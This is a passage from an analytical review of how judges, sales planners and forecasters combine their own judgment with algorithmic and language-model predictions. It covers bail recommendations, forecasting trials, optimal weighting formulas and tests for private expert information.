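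Albright also estimates that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the recommendation's effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Just above the line, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so the effect is a 30–40% increase on that share.

Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. These cases are the most telling because a judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that such people are low-risk.

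Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the legislature's advice. This fits the early figures from Utah, where lenient recommendations changed decisions but harsh ones didn't. Other explanations fit too. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for an override, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The effect may also fade. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that sentencing recommendations in Virginia influenced judges less over time.

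Whatever the explanation, it limits what judging first could achieve. If a judge follows a recommendation because it protects her, it will still protect her even if she first writes down her own estimate of the risk. She could keep her estimate at 60% and still release the defendant.

### How a trial can change the judge

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of a trial can affect how judges respond to scores. In the Dane County trial, a single judge saw the score in about half the cases. If she wants to treat all defendants alike, she might ignore a score that is available for only some of them. She might also learn from the scores she sees and apply those lessons to cases without one. Either way, the trial would underestimate the effect of giving her a score every time.

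They describe the first possibility with a simple model, which applies when the judge would have decided differently from the recommendation:

chance of following it = base rate + *a* × share of earlier cases with a score

Suppose the base rate is 10% and *a* is 40%. A judge who sees scores in half her cases will follow 30% of the recommendations she disagrees with, and a judge who sees them in every case will follow 50%. The effect measured in the trial would then be only three fifths of the effect of using the score in every case.

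Other habits could bias the result in the opposite direction. If a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, she may follow a smaller share of them when she gets more, and a trial that shows half the scores would overestimate their effect. The tool's accuracy also matters, because judges who see it make mistakes may stop relying on it.

Raji and Liu simulated these habits using the Dane County data. In one simulation, changing how the trial assigned scores to judges made the estimated effect up to ten times as large for non-white women, a small group, but hardly changed it for white men. Raji and Liu assumed the habits in their simulations, so the results aren't evidence that the Dane County judge had them. The original researchers had checked whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this check shuffled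 the order of the cases but kept the share with a score the same, so it couldn't detect a habit that depended on that share.

Experiments with lay people give mixed support. Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from the algorithm's earlier estimates, and such learning would make decisions with and without a score more alike. But in Noti and Chen's experiment, people who happened to see the estimate in fewer cases followed it more, the opposite of what the model above predicts.

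A trial that varied whether judges saw the score before or after making their own estimate would face the same difficulty. If a judge wrote down her own estimate first in half her cases, she might start forming one first in the other half too, and the trial would understate the difference between the two orders. Raji and Liu suggest assigning each judge to a single order. That would require many judges, because they vary so much in skill and leniency. Each judge could instead use one order for several months and then switch, although she might keep some habits from the first order. The trial should also record the judge's final estimate of the risk as well as her decision. If she releases more people after seeing a lenient recommendation but her estimates stay the same, the recommendation has changed how much risk she is willing to take.

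## Do forecasters do better if they forecast before seeing the machine's number?

Forecasts are easier to check than bail decisions because a company finds out how much it sold, while nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of forecasts from people working with forecasting programs, both in companies and in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. None of the large studies randomly assigned people to forecast before or after seeing the machine's number, so the evidence about order is indirect. It suggests that people give the machine's forecast too little weight in either order, and that order matters less than whether people have information the machine lacks.

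### Planners who correct the software

Companies that make or sell goods need a sales forecast for every product, and software usually produces the first one. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this process at a drug company, a food company, a household goods manufacturer and a retailer. At the start of each month, or each week at the retailer, the software extrapolated from past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then reviewed these forecasts together, using information such as promotion plans and weather reports, and agreed on the final figures. The software's number stood unless they changed it, so this was machine-first review.

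The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer, which had far more forecasts, changed 8% of them in one group of products and 14% in another.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from the four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attributed to optimism.

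Large changes probably helped because they tended to reflect information the software lacked. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 bottles of shampoo, but a planner knows that a supermarket is about to halve the price. She might raise the forecast to 1,600, and even a rough guess at the promotion's effect should beat ignoring it. Someone who changes 1,000 to 1,030 probably has no such news and may be reacting to a chance rise in last month's sales. But planners chose which forecasts to change and by how much, so the results don't show that they should have made their small changes larger.

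Anchoring doesn't explain the upward mistakes. Planners who stayed too close to the software's number would change forecasts in the right direction but not by enough, so they wouldn't raise a forecast that should have come down. It also isn't obvious that forecasting first would reduce optimism, since a sales manager who expects a promotion to go well will expect that whether or not he has seen the software's number.

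Forecasting first would also take a lot of time. One of the retailer's product groups contained 592 products, with new forecasts every week. Forecasters could save time by writing down only their private information and its likely effect, such as "600 extra bottles from the promotion", before looking at the software's forecast. This would at least record information the software lacked, but it would need its own trial.

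### Forecasting first and holding on to the forecast

In Lim and O'Connor's *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (1995), people made their own forecasts, then saw a statistical forecast and could revise. They gave the statistical forecast too little weight even when it was reliable. According to Fildes and colleagues, people kept making adjustments even when a display showed them that these were reducing their accuracy and costing them money.

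The order alone doesn't explain this, because the planners saw the software's number first and still made many harmful changes. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they show that people depart too readily from good statistical forecasts, whether they see them before or after making their own.

The laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review suggest that people often adjust statistical forecasts when they have no extra information, partly because they see patterns in random variation, and that this makes the forecasts worse. Adjustments usually help when people know about an event that the statistical method doesn't account for, as long as the information is reliable and the event's effect is large enough to distinguish from normal variation.

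### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

Political forecasters can often draw on news that isn't in historical data. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, funded by the American government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, tested whether machine forecasts would help them. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report an eight-month trial in 2019 in which 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions on topics such as conflicts, disease outbreaks and exchange rates.

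The researchers randomly assigned 547 of these people to three groups. These 547 were online workers who were paid $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The first group saw charts of past data. The second saw the charts and a machine forecast, which a standard statistical method had extrapolated from that data. The third could also adjust the machine forecast or choose a different method. The other 538 people had no charts or machine forecasts and used a separate website run by the competition's evaluators.

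The table gives their Brier scores, which the researchers rescaled for each question so that 0 is average and lower scores are better. The last column shows the cutoff score for the best quarter of results.

| What forecasters saw | People | Average | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid (separate website) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
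| Charts and machine forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable machine forecast | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

People without any aid had the best average, but they used a different website, so the charts may not be the reason. In the fairer comparison, between randomly assigned groups, adding a machine forecast to the charts improved the average by only 0.012, about 1% of a standard deviation. The machine had a forecast for just 177 of the questions, which diluted any effect. Even if the whole improvement came from those questions, it would be only about 0.03 on each.

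Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Their evidence is that the best quarter of results improved more than the average. But scores in the group that saw the plain machine forecast were also more spread out than in the other groups, so the good results may have come with some very bad ones. A few of the machine's forecasts were badly wrong, often because of faulty data, and people who followed those would have done worse than people who never saw them.

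None of the groups had to enter a forecast before seeing the machine's. The question page showed the chart and the machine forecast above the answer sliders, so the groups with machine forecasts followed the advice-first order. Some people may have made up their minds before looking at the chart, but the website didn't record this. Where possible, three of each person's five weekly forecasts had to be updates to earlier ones, so by then they had already made their own forecast and seen the machine's.

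The competition's main result was that the best hybrid system's combined forecast scored about 10% better than that of the best system without machine forecasts (0.3065 against 0.3398, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0, the best, to 2). But the hybrid system combined forecasts from both websites, so it had about twice as many forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 31% of the advantage came from a better method of combining forecasts, 66% from including the hybrid website's forecasters, and only 3% from adding the machine's forecasts directly.

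Access to the machine's predictions may also have helped the forecasters. Combined forecasts from people who could see the predictions scored 6% better than those from people who couldn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### The machine's pull on individuals and on the crowd

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, measured how far a machine forecast moved people in an earlier round of the competition, with unpaid volunteers. Half of the design will be familiar from the later trial: one group saw charts, and the other saw charts with a machine forecast. The researchers assumed that each person in the second group combined the two opinions in a fixed proportion:

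forecast = *α* × own belief + (1 − *α*) × machine's forecast

Nobody had recorded their own belief before seeing the machine's forecast, so the researchers used the charts-only group's forecasts to estimate what the other group would have believed without it. Because the groups were formed at random, this works for the group's average belief but not for any individual's.

On average, *α* was 0.86, so people gave the machine a weight of about 14%. That is well below the 39% that people typically give advice after judging first. It is about the same as in the Pennsylvania re-arrest experiment, where the advice-first group closed about 14% of the distance to the algorithm's estimates. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap between 14% and 39% to the order in which people judged and saw advice, but people who saw the machine's number from the start were clearly not anchored to it.

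The weight looks too low, since the machine was about as accurate as the people using it. If a forecaster and a machine make independent errors of the same average size, giving the machine a weight of 14% cuts the forecaster's error variance by about a quarter, while an equal split would halve it. Yet when Abeliuk and colleagues simulated people who trusted the machine more on every question, the losses on questions where it did badly were at least as large as the gains on questions where it did well. People therefore needed to get better at recognizing which questions the machine would do well on.

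Some forecasters could already tell when to rely on the machine. The researchers measured skill on 126 other questions that had no machine forecasts, which is a better test than looking at who did best in the end. When the machine's forecast didn't support the view their group already leaned towards, skilled forecasters gave it about 15% of the weight and less skilled ones about 7%. Only the skilled forecasters clearly relied on the machine more when it was more accurate than most people. When the machine did support the group's leaning, everyone tended to give it more weight, though agreement with the group is a poor guide to whether the machine is right.

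One question, about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018, shows how an early machine forecast can do harm. People who could see the machine's forecast and people who couldn't gave similar answers at first. As the date approached, those without it moved towards the right answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to the machine's. This pattern is consistent with anchoring, but a single question can't show how often it happens.

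Seeing the machine's forecast also made people's forecasts more alike. If everyone moves 14% of the way towards the same number, the gap between any two people shrinks to 86% of its original size. The variance depends on the squares of these gaps, so it shrinks to 0.86², or 74%. The actual variance was 0.052 among people who saw the machine's forecast, which is 71% of the 0.073 among people who didn't.

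This matters because a crowd is accurate partly because its members disagree. For any set of forecasts:

squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose two people give an event a 50% and a 90% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is 0.13 minus the variance of their forecasts, 0.04. So if a machine makes people's forecasts more alike, their average squared error must fall by at least as much as the variance does, or the crowd's forecast gets worse. With the figures from Abeliuk and colleagues, the average squared error would have to fall by 0.021 for the crowd's forecast to stay as accurate as it was.

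People who move their forecasts towards an accurate machine's can easily improve that much, and in the 2019 trial the crowd that saw machine forecasts did at least as well as the crowd that didn't. But forecasts made without seeing the machine's answer are more useful for combining with it later. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used the competition's data to test a fixed rule for combining people and machines, and chose participants who hadn't seen any machine predictions.

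### Asking a language model for help

Unlike a chart of a statistical forecast, a language model can explain its predictions, answer questions and comment on a user's own forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested language-model assistants with 991 people in November 2023. Participants predicted six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights on 31 December and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December.

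Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers told one group's model to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They told the other group's model to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A third group had a much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

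When the researchers asked the deliberately poor assistant the six questions directly, its answers were 13% to 471% too high. The good assistant's answers were off by 4% to 55% and were closer to the truth on all six questions. Yet people who used the poor assistant did about as well as those who used the good one, and both groups did better than the third. The table shows the groups' errors (lower is better), which the researchers scaled to make different questions comparable.

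| | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Weak model, no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Group's median forecast, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Much of the poor assistant's success comes from one question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of computing power that runs to hundreds of millions in the units the question used. Many participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin and gave answers that were far too low. The poor assistant's users gave much higher numbers and so came closer. Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned to leave this question out, but without it the good assistant's users did best.

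With the Bitcoin question excluded, the poor assistant's users still did better than the third group, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty helped people think. Results on individual questions give this some support. On the question about the number of flights, the poor assistant's users had the smallest errors of any group, although the assistant's answer was 46% too high. But language models give varying answers to the same question, so some participants may have received better numbers than the researchers did.

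The last row of the table, which leaves out the Bitcoin question, is less encouraging. The median forecast of the poor assistant's users had almost twice the error of the third group's median, although the average user was more accurate than the average person in the third group. An assistant could cause both results by preventing wild guesses while steering many people towards the same wrong number. The median could then get worse because an error that most people share moves it, while wild guesses in opposite directions hardly affect it.

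The experiment can't isolate the effect of order. Participants had the assistant open throughout, had to send it at least one message, and never recorded a forecast before using it. Some may have asked for a number before reading the question properly, and others may have settled on a forecast and then asked the assistant to criticise it. Participants who typed in their own guess may also have influenced the assistant's reply, as Reif and colleagues found with human advisers. The researchers didn't assign anyone to these approaches, and the third group had a weaker model and got no forecasts from it, so the differences between groups show only what a better assistant adds.

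### Checking a guess against the model

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small study in Berkeley, California, of how people chose to use a language model. Ming put 78 students and other adults into teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events, and then each member gave a forecast. Twelve teams worked without a language model, and fourteen had one of four models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro.

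Ming later sorted the people who had a model by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted its answer with little thought of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they already had, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

| | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 14.7 |
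| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Language models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's odds | – | 3.5 |

The Validators followed something like the human-first order, and they did far worse than people with no model at all. This is only limited evidence against judging first, because people chose their own styles instead of being randomly assigned to them, and their choices were related to ability. The Cyborgs scored higher than the other model users on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast better in any order. There were also only nine Validators, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Team members discussed the questions together, so the nine provide less evidence than nine people forecasting independently would.

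The Validators' score is also too bad for the order alone to be a likely cause. They did worse than someone answering 50% every time, even though the models they consulted were mostly right. Either they were unusually poor forecasters to begin with, or the model made them more confident in wrong guesses. Someone who gives a 60% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 36, but if a chat with the model raises her forecast to 90%, she scores 81. Ming's notes support the second explanation, since they describe Validators as using the model to firm up their reasoning instead of challenging it. Someone who judges first could instead ask the model for the best reasons to think her guess is wrong.

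Ming also gave ten more teams a small model that responded with questions instead of answers. The share of Cyborgs was higher (30% compared with 21%), but people who would otherwise have copied the model did no better than people without one. They scored 14.9, which was worse than the 10.4 for Automators who could see an answer. Users disliked the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10. Having to think for themselves thus made some people less accurate when they never saw the machine's answer. In the human-first order, people do see it, after making their own forecast.

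Ming describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one that would assign people to different styles where possible.

### What is still missing

No experiment from 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to forecast real events before or after seeing a current language model's answer. The closest is *Thinking Twice*, in which people did better with generative AI if they had to try alone first. In most recent studies of AI advice, everyone answers before seeing the advice. Participants did so in the city-management game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, in all 160 rounds of the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, and in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which tested what happens when an AI sometimes gives no advice.

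A forecasting trial would also face a problem that a trial with risk scores might not, because people forecast the same thing repeatedly. Forecasters return to a question for weeks as news comes in, and planners forecast the same products every month. Only their first forecast on each question can be entirely unaided, because by the next one they have seen the machine's earlier number. Any benefit of forecasting first might therefore fade with each update, and a trial that scored only the first day's forecasts would miss this.

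The machines have also improved greatly since the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, though Metaculus, a forecasting website, found professionals still slightly ahead in a tournament in early 2026. Most people are much less accurate than superforecasters, so they now lose more accuracy by sticking to their own forecasts. If a machine's error variance is a third of a forecaster's and their errors are independent, a forecaster who gives the machine a weight of 14% still removes only about a quarter of her error variance, while the best weight would remove three quarters.

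## Does a separate human judgment add anything when the algorithm predicts better?

Someone who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still help improve its predictions if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a planner's sales forecasts are typically off by three crates and the software's by two. A weighted average of the two forecasts can beat the software alone if she does well in some of the months when the software does badly. But her forecast adds nothing if she makes the software's mistakes plus some of her own. The order of judging matters because people who see the algorithm's answer first may come to share its mistakes.

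### How much weight a weaker forecaster deserves

The best weight depends on the typical size of the person's errors (*h*), the typical size of the machine's (*m*) and the correlation between them (*r*). Here "typical size" means the square root of the error variance. If neither tends to guess too high or too low:

best weight on the person = (*m*² − *r*·*h*·*m*) / (*h*² + *m*² − 2·*r*·*h*·*m*)

The machine gets the remaining weight. When *r* is 0, this is the rule given earlier for a judge and an adviser whose errors are independent.

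For the planner and her software, *h* is 3 and *m* is 2. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the best weight on her judgment is (4 − 1.2) / (9 + 4 − 2.4), or about 0.26. The error variance then falls from 4 with the software alone to about 3.3. The table shows how quickly this gain shrinks as their errors become more correlated.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance of an equal split |
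|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 3.26 | 3.85 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 3.69 | 4.45 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 3.97 | 5.05 |
| 2/3 | 0% | 4.00 | 5.25 |

Her weight reaches zero when the correlation equals *m*/*h*, here two thirds. The better the machine is relative to the person, the more independent her errors must be for her judgment to add anything. If its errors were a third the size of hers, the correlation would have to be below one third.

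Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive an equivalent but more intuitive condition. A second forecaster helps if the truth tends to lie on her side of the existing forecast when she disagrees with it. Large disagreements aren't enough, because they may only mean she is often wrong.

Combining the human forecast with the software's beats the software alone only if the human forecast gets less than twice its best weight. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 53%, so an equal split, which some tests use for human and machine essay scores, would only just help. A planner who forecasts first and then moves 39% of the way towards the software, as people do on average in studies of advice, keeps a weight of 61% on her own forecast. Her forecast contains useful information, but she gives it too much weight. Her error variance falls from 9 to 4.5, while copying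 the software would have reduced it to 4.

With yes/no events, part of every error is luck, since a 70% forecast misses by 30 or 70 points even when 70% is the right probability. Both forecasters share this luck, so their measured errors look highly correlated. This correlation doesn't make the second forecaster useless, because luck adds the same amount to *h*², *m*² and *r*·*h*·*m* and so cancels out of the formula.

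### What changes when the person sees the machine's answer first

Suppose the planner sees the software's forecast before making her own, and this always moves her 39% of the way towards it from the forecast she would have made alone. The correlation between her errors and the software's rises from 0.2 to 0.54. In principle, the company loses no accuracy. A rule that gives her new forecast a weight of 43% brings the error variance back to 3.26, because it exactly offsets her shift towards the software's forecast.

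In practice, people shift toward the algorithm's answer by different amounts, and when they see that answer first, nobody records how far they shifted. If the planner copies the software in some months and ignores it in others, no single weighting of her forecast against the software's suits both. She may also stop looking for reasons to doubt a number that seems plausible, and then no forecast includes the reasons she would have found.

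Tiwari and colleagues found this kind of loss in language models. They had four models forecast 4,974 questions, with and without seeing an outside forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical method. Seeing it made the models' forecasts more accurate. But the correlation between the models' forecasts and the outside ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the most that could be gained by combining the two fell by about half. That potential gain would have stayed the same if the models had moved a fixed share of the way toward the outside forecast. Imitating the outside forecast on the questions where they had something to add would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models did that.

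In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of combining human and machine forecasts. They showed language models the median forecast of a human crowd and let the models revise their own forecasts. The revised forecasts were less accurate than a simple average of the human and machine forecasts.

In both studies, the machine revised its forecast after seeing an outside one, so they are only indirect evidence about people who see a machine's forecast. Some evidence suggests that people are affected too. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd's combined answer worse. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition also found that people's forecasts became more alike when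 they could see the machine's. Judging before seeing the machine's forecast protects against this, though not against habits learned from its earlier answers.

### Testing for private information

A company can estimate the best weight to give human judgment from past forecasts, but a hospital or court may first want to know whether its staff have any useful information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing the staff's accuracy with the algorithm's can't settle this. Private information helped a few judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study beat the algorithm, but someone can have such information and still predict less accurately than the algorithm.

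Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain how an expert can predict worse than an algorithm and still add information. Suppose an outcome depends on one fact that both the expert and the algorithm can see and another that only the expert can see. The algorithm weighs the shared fact precisely. The expert considers only whether each fact is favourable or unfavourable, and her mood adds some random error. She can easily predict less accurately than the algorithm overall, even though its data can't replace what she knows about the second fact.

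Their test uses pairs of cases that are identical in the algorithm's data. If the expert has no useful private information, swapping her two decisions within a pair should not change her accuracy on average. The researchers swap decisions at random across many pairs, count the errors and repeat this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the expert must be telling apart cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish.

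Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. They counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to return within 30 days. This was true of about 42% of patients.

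| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate overall than a simple cut-off, mainly because they admitted nearly everyone to avoid sending a seriously ill patient home. A cut-off of 1 was almost as safe and avoided more unnecessary admissions.

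The test nevertheless showed that the doctors had information the score didn't use. It compared 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts used in the score. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need the hospital. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Their advantage may come partly from asking whether patients take blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

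This is good evidence that the doctors knew something the score didn't capture. However, the test assumes that the decision to admit a patient doesn't affect the outcome, and a patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get urgent treatment than an equally ill patient at home. Some admissions would then look correct only because they happened. This problem is smaller here because a specialist, usually not the emergency doctor, decided on urgent treatment, and because the researchers could see whether patients who went home came back.

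The test also shows only that private information exists, not how useful it is. It doesn't justify giving doctors the final decision either, since their decisions mixed this information with a great deal of caution. If much of their advantage came from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the score. Information is private only if the algorithm lacks it, so a doctor's advantage over a score based on nine facts may disappear against a program that reads the whole medical record. The test would also be harder to run against such a program, because two patients rarely have identical records. For richer data, Alur and colleagues suggest instead training one program on the data alone and another on the data plus the expert's judgment, then seeing which predicts new cases better.

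The paired test can also help show whether the order of judging matters. The algorithm gives the same answer for two cases with identical data, so its answer can't explain why an expert treats them differently, and the test works even if she saw that answer first. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to judge before or after seeing the score, then compare how often each group picks the right patient from such pairs. If seeing the score first makes doctors overlook what they know, the doctors who saw it first should do worse. This would directly measure the loss of private information, which the re-arrest experiments couldn't do.

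### When the expert acts as well as predicts

An expert's decision is often meant to change the outcome, which makes private information harder to detect. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to student advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of falling behind. In a randomised trial, intensive advising by these advisers raised students' grades and graduation rates. The advisers recorded what they did at each meeting by choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's timetable or recommending career counselling.

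An adviser might learn that a student can't walk far because of a medical condition and help her choose classes in nearby buildings. The software has no record of the condition. To look for such cases, the researchers paired students whose data were similar and checked whether swapping the advisers' actions within each pair weakened the link between those actions and the students' later results.

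Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test. They made up 67% of all the actions advisers recorded, so the researchers estimate that about two thirds of actions may have drawn on information the software lacked. This is an upper estimate, partly because the test assessed kinds of action rather than individual actions. If timetable corrections pass, for instance, every timetable correction is counted. Some actions may also be linked to results for reasons unrelated to the adviser's knowledge. For example, students who already plan to return next term are more likely to ask for a timetable.

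Three of the five actions were linked to worse grades. Advisers may have been harming students, or they may have noticed problems the software missed and helped the students most in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students, actions and results can't distinguish between such explanations without further assumptions. So they also read the advisers' notes, which often mention money problems and personal circumstances. This supports the second explanation, though the notes can't show how the students would have done without help.

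A bigger problem is that the software's risk scores were no longer available, so the researchers instead used students' details from when they enrolled, such as school grades and family income. An adviser who reacted to poor university grades from the previous term could seem to have private information, even though the software may have had those grades too. The study makes it plausible that advisers used what they learned in conversation, but the two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how often they did.

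### Why people with AI advice often do worse than the AI

A person who has something to add to an algorithm's prediction may still add it badly. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled earlier experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

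The formula shows one way this can happen. People's habit of favouring their own view does little harm when they are the better forecasters, but when the machine is better, it can easily lead them to give their view more than twice the best weight. The experiments used older systems, but the problem grows as machines improve.

Later research has put more effort into fixed rules that combine separate answers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* tests the tie-break rule described at the start, in which a second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, then:

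accuracy = *p*·*a* + *p*·(1 − *a*)·*p* + (1 − *p*)·*a*·*p*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the rule is right 80.5% of the time, and a majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time. The rule also needs fewer human judgments, on average 1.4 per case compared with 2.4 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

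The rule overturns the AI's answer only when two people independently reject it. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are better evidence than the AI. With independent errors, this requires:

*a* < *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

The limit is an AI accuracy of about 84% when people are right 70% of the time, and 69% when they are right 60% of the time.

The researchers applied the rule to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, re-arrest and world events. In all six, it was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than votes by 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset, including the re-arrest dataset, where the AI was only slightly better than the people.

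This is probably because people tend to make the same mistakes, so a second person's agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes. In the re-arrest data, people's answers were also slightly more like the algorithm's than like each other's. An organisation that must have a human approve every decision has good reason to use the rule, but one that cares only about accuracy would have done better in all six cases by using the AI's answer.

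### Rules that learn the weights

The tie-break rule gives people the same power however good the AI is. A rule that learns from past results can reduce people's weight to almost nothing when they have little to add. Tiwari and colleagues tested such a rule with the roles reversed, so the machine was the weaker forecaster. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still improved the score by 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

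The models helped most where the outside forecast drew on few people. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the rule gave the models a combined weight of about 20%, compared with 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, where many people bet, the improvement was close to zero. Prices in a busy market probably already reflect most of the information in a language model's forecast. But the researchers didn't vary participation themselves, so other differences between the questions could explain the pattern.

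These results show that a clearly weaker forecaster can be worth including, but the gain is small. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size and could have been due to chance. The models were older and had no access to news searches, so a current system might add more.

The same method could set the weight given to a person's judgment when the algorithm predicts better than she does, as long as the organisation has enough of her independent judgments to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues' rule didn't start combining forecasts until it had 150 past questions with known outcomes. The need for such data is a practical reason to record a person's first judgment, even if she never revises it. The estimated weight also has to be fairly accurate. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the planner's best weight is 7%, so a company that gave her 15% would do worse than with the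 software alone.

Markets offer a different way to combine people and machines, because traders who are more confident can buy more. Chakravorti and colleagues ran markets in 2023 on whether published studies would hold up when other scientists repeated them. Researchers traded alongside programs that had learned from 402 earlier attempts to repeat studies. The table shows the average error. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.50.

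| Field | Programs only | People only | People and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Marketing | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Political science | 0.48 | – | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.46 | – | 0.49 |

Adding people helped the programs in four fields and hurt them in two, but each field had only five studies, so any of these differences could be luck. Most scores are also close to what someone would get by always answering 50%. In psychology, people did much better without the programs, possibly because the programs' trades moved the price, which people could see while forming their own views. A market with both kinds of trader therefore doesn't keep human and machine judgments separate.

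### How good AI forecasters are now

Whether people can still improve forecasts of world events depends on how their errors compare with those of current AI systems. Live tournaments are the best guide to this. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on forecasting with language models, warns that tests on past events can overstate models' accuracy, because a model may have been exposed to the outcome through its training data or a document written after the event.

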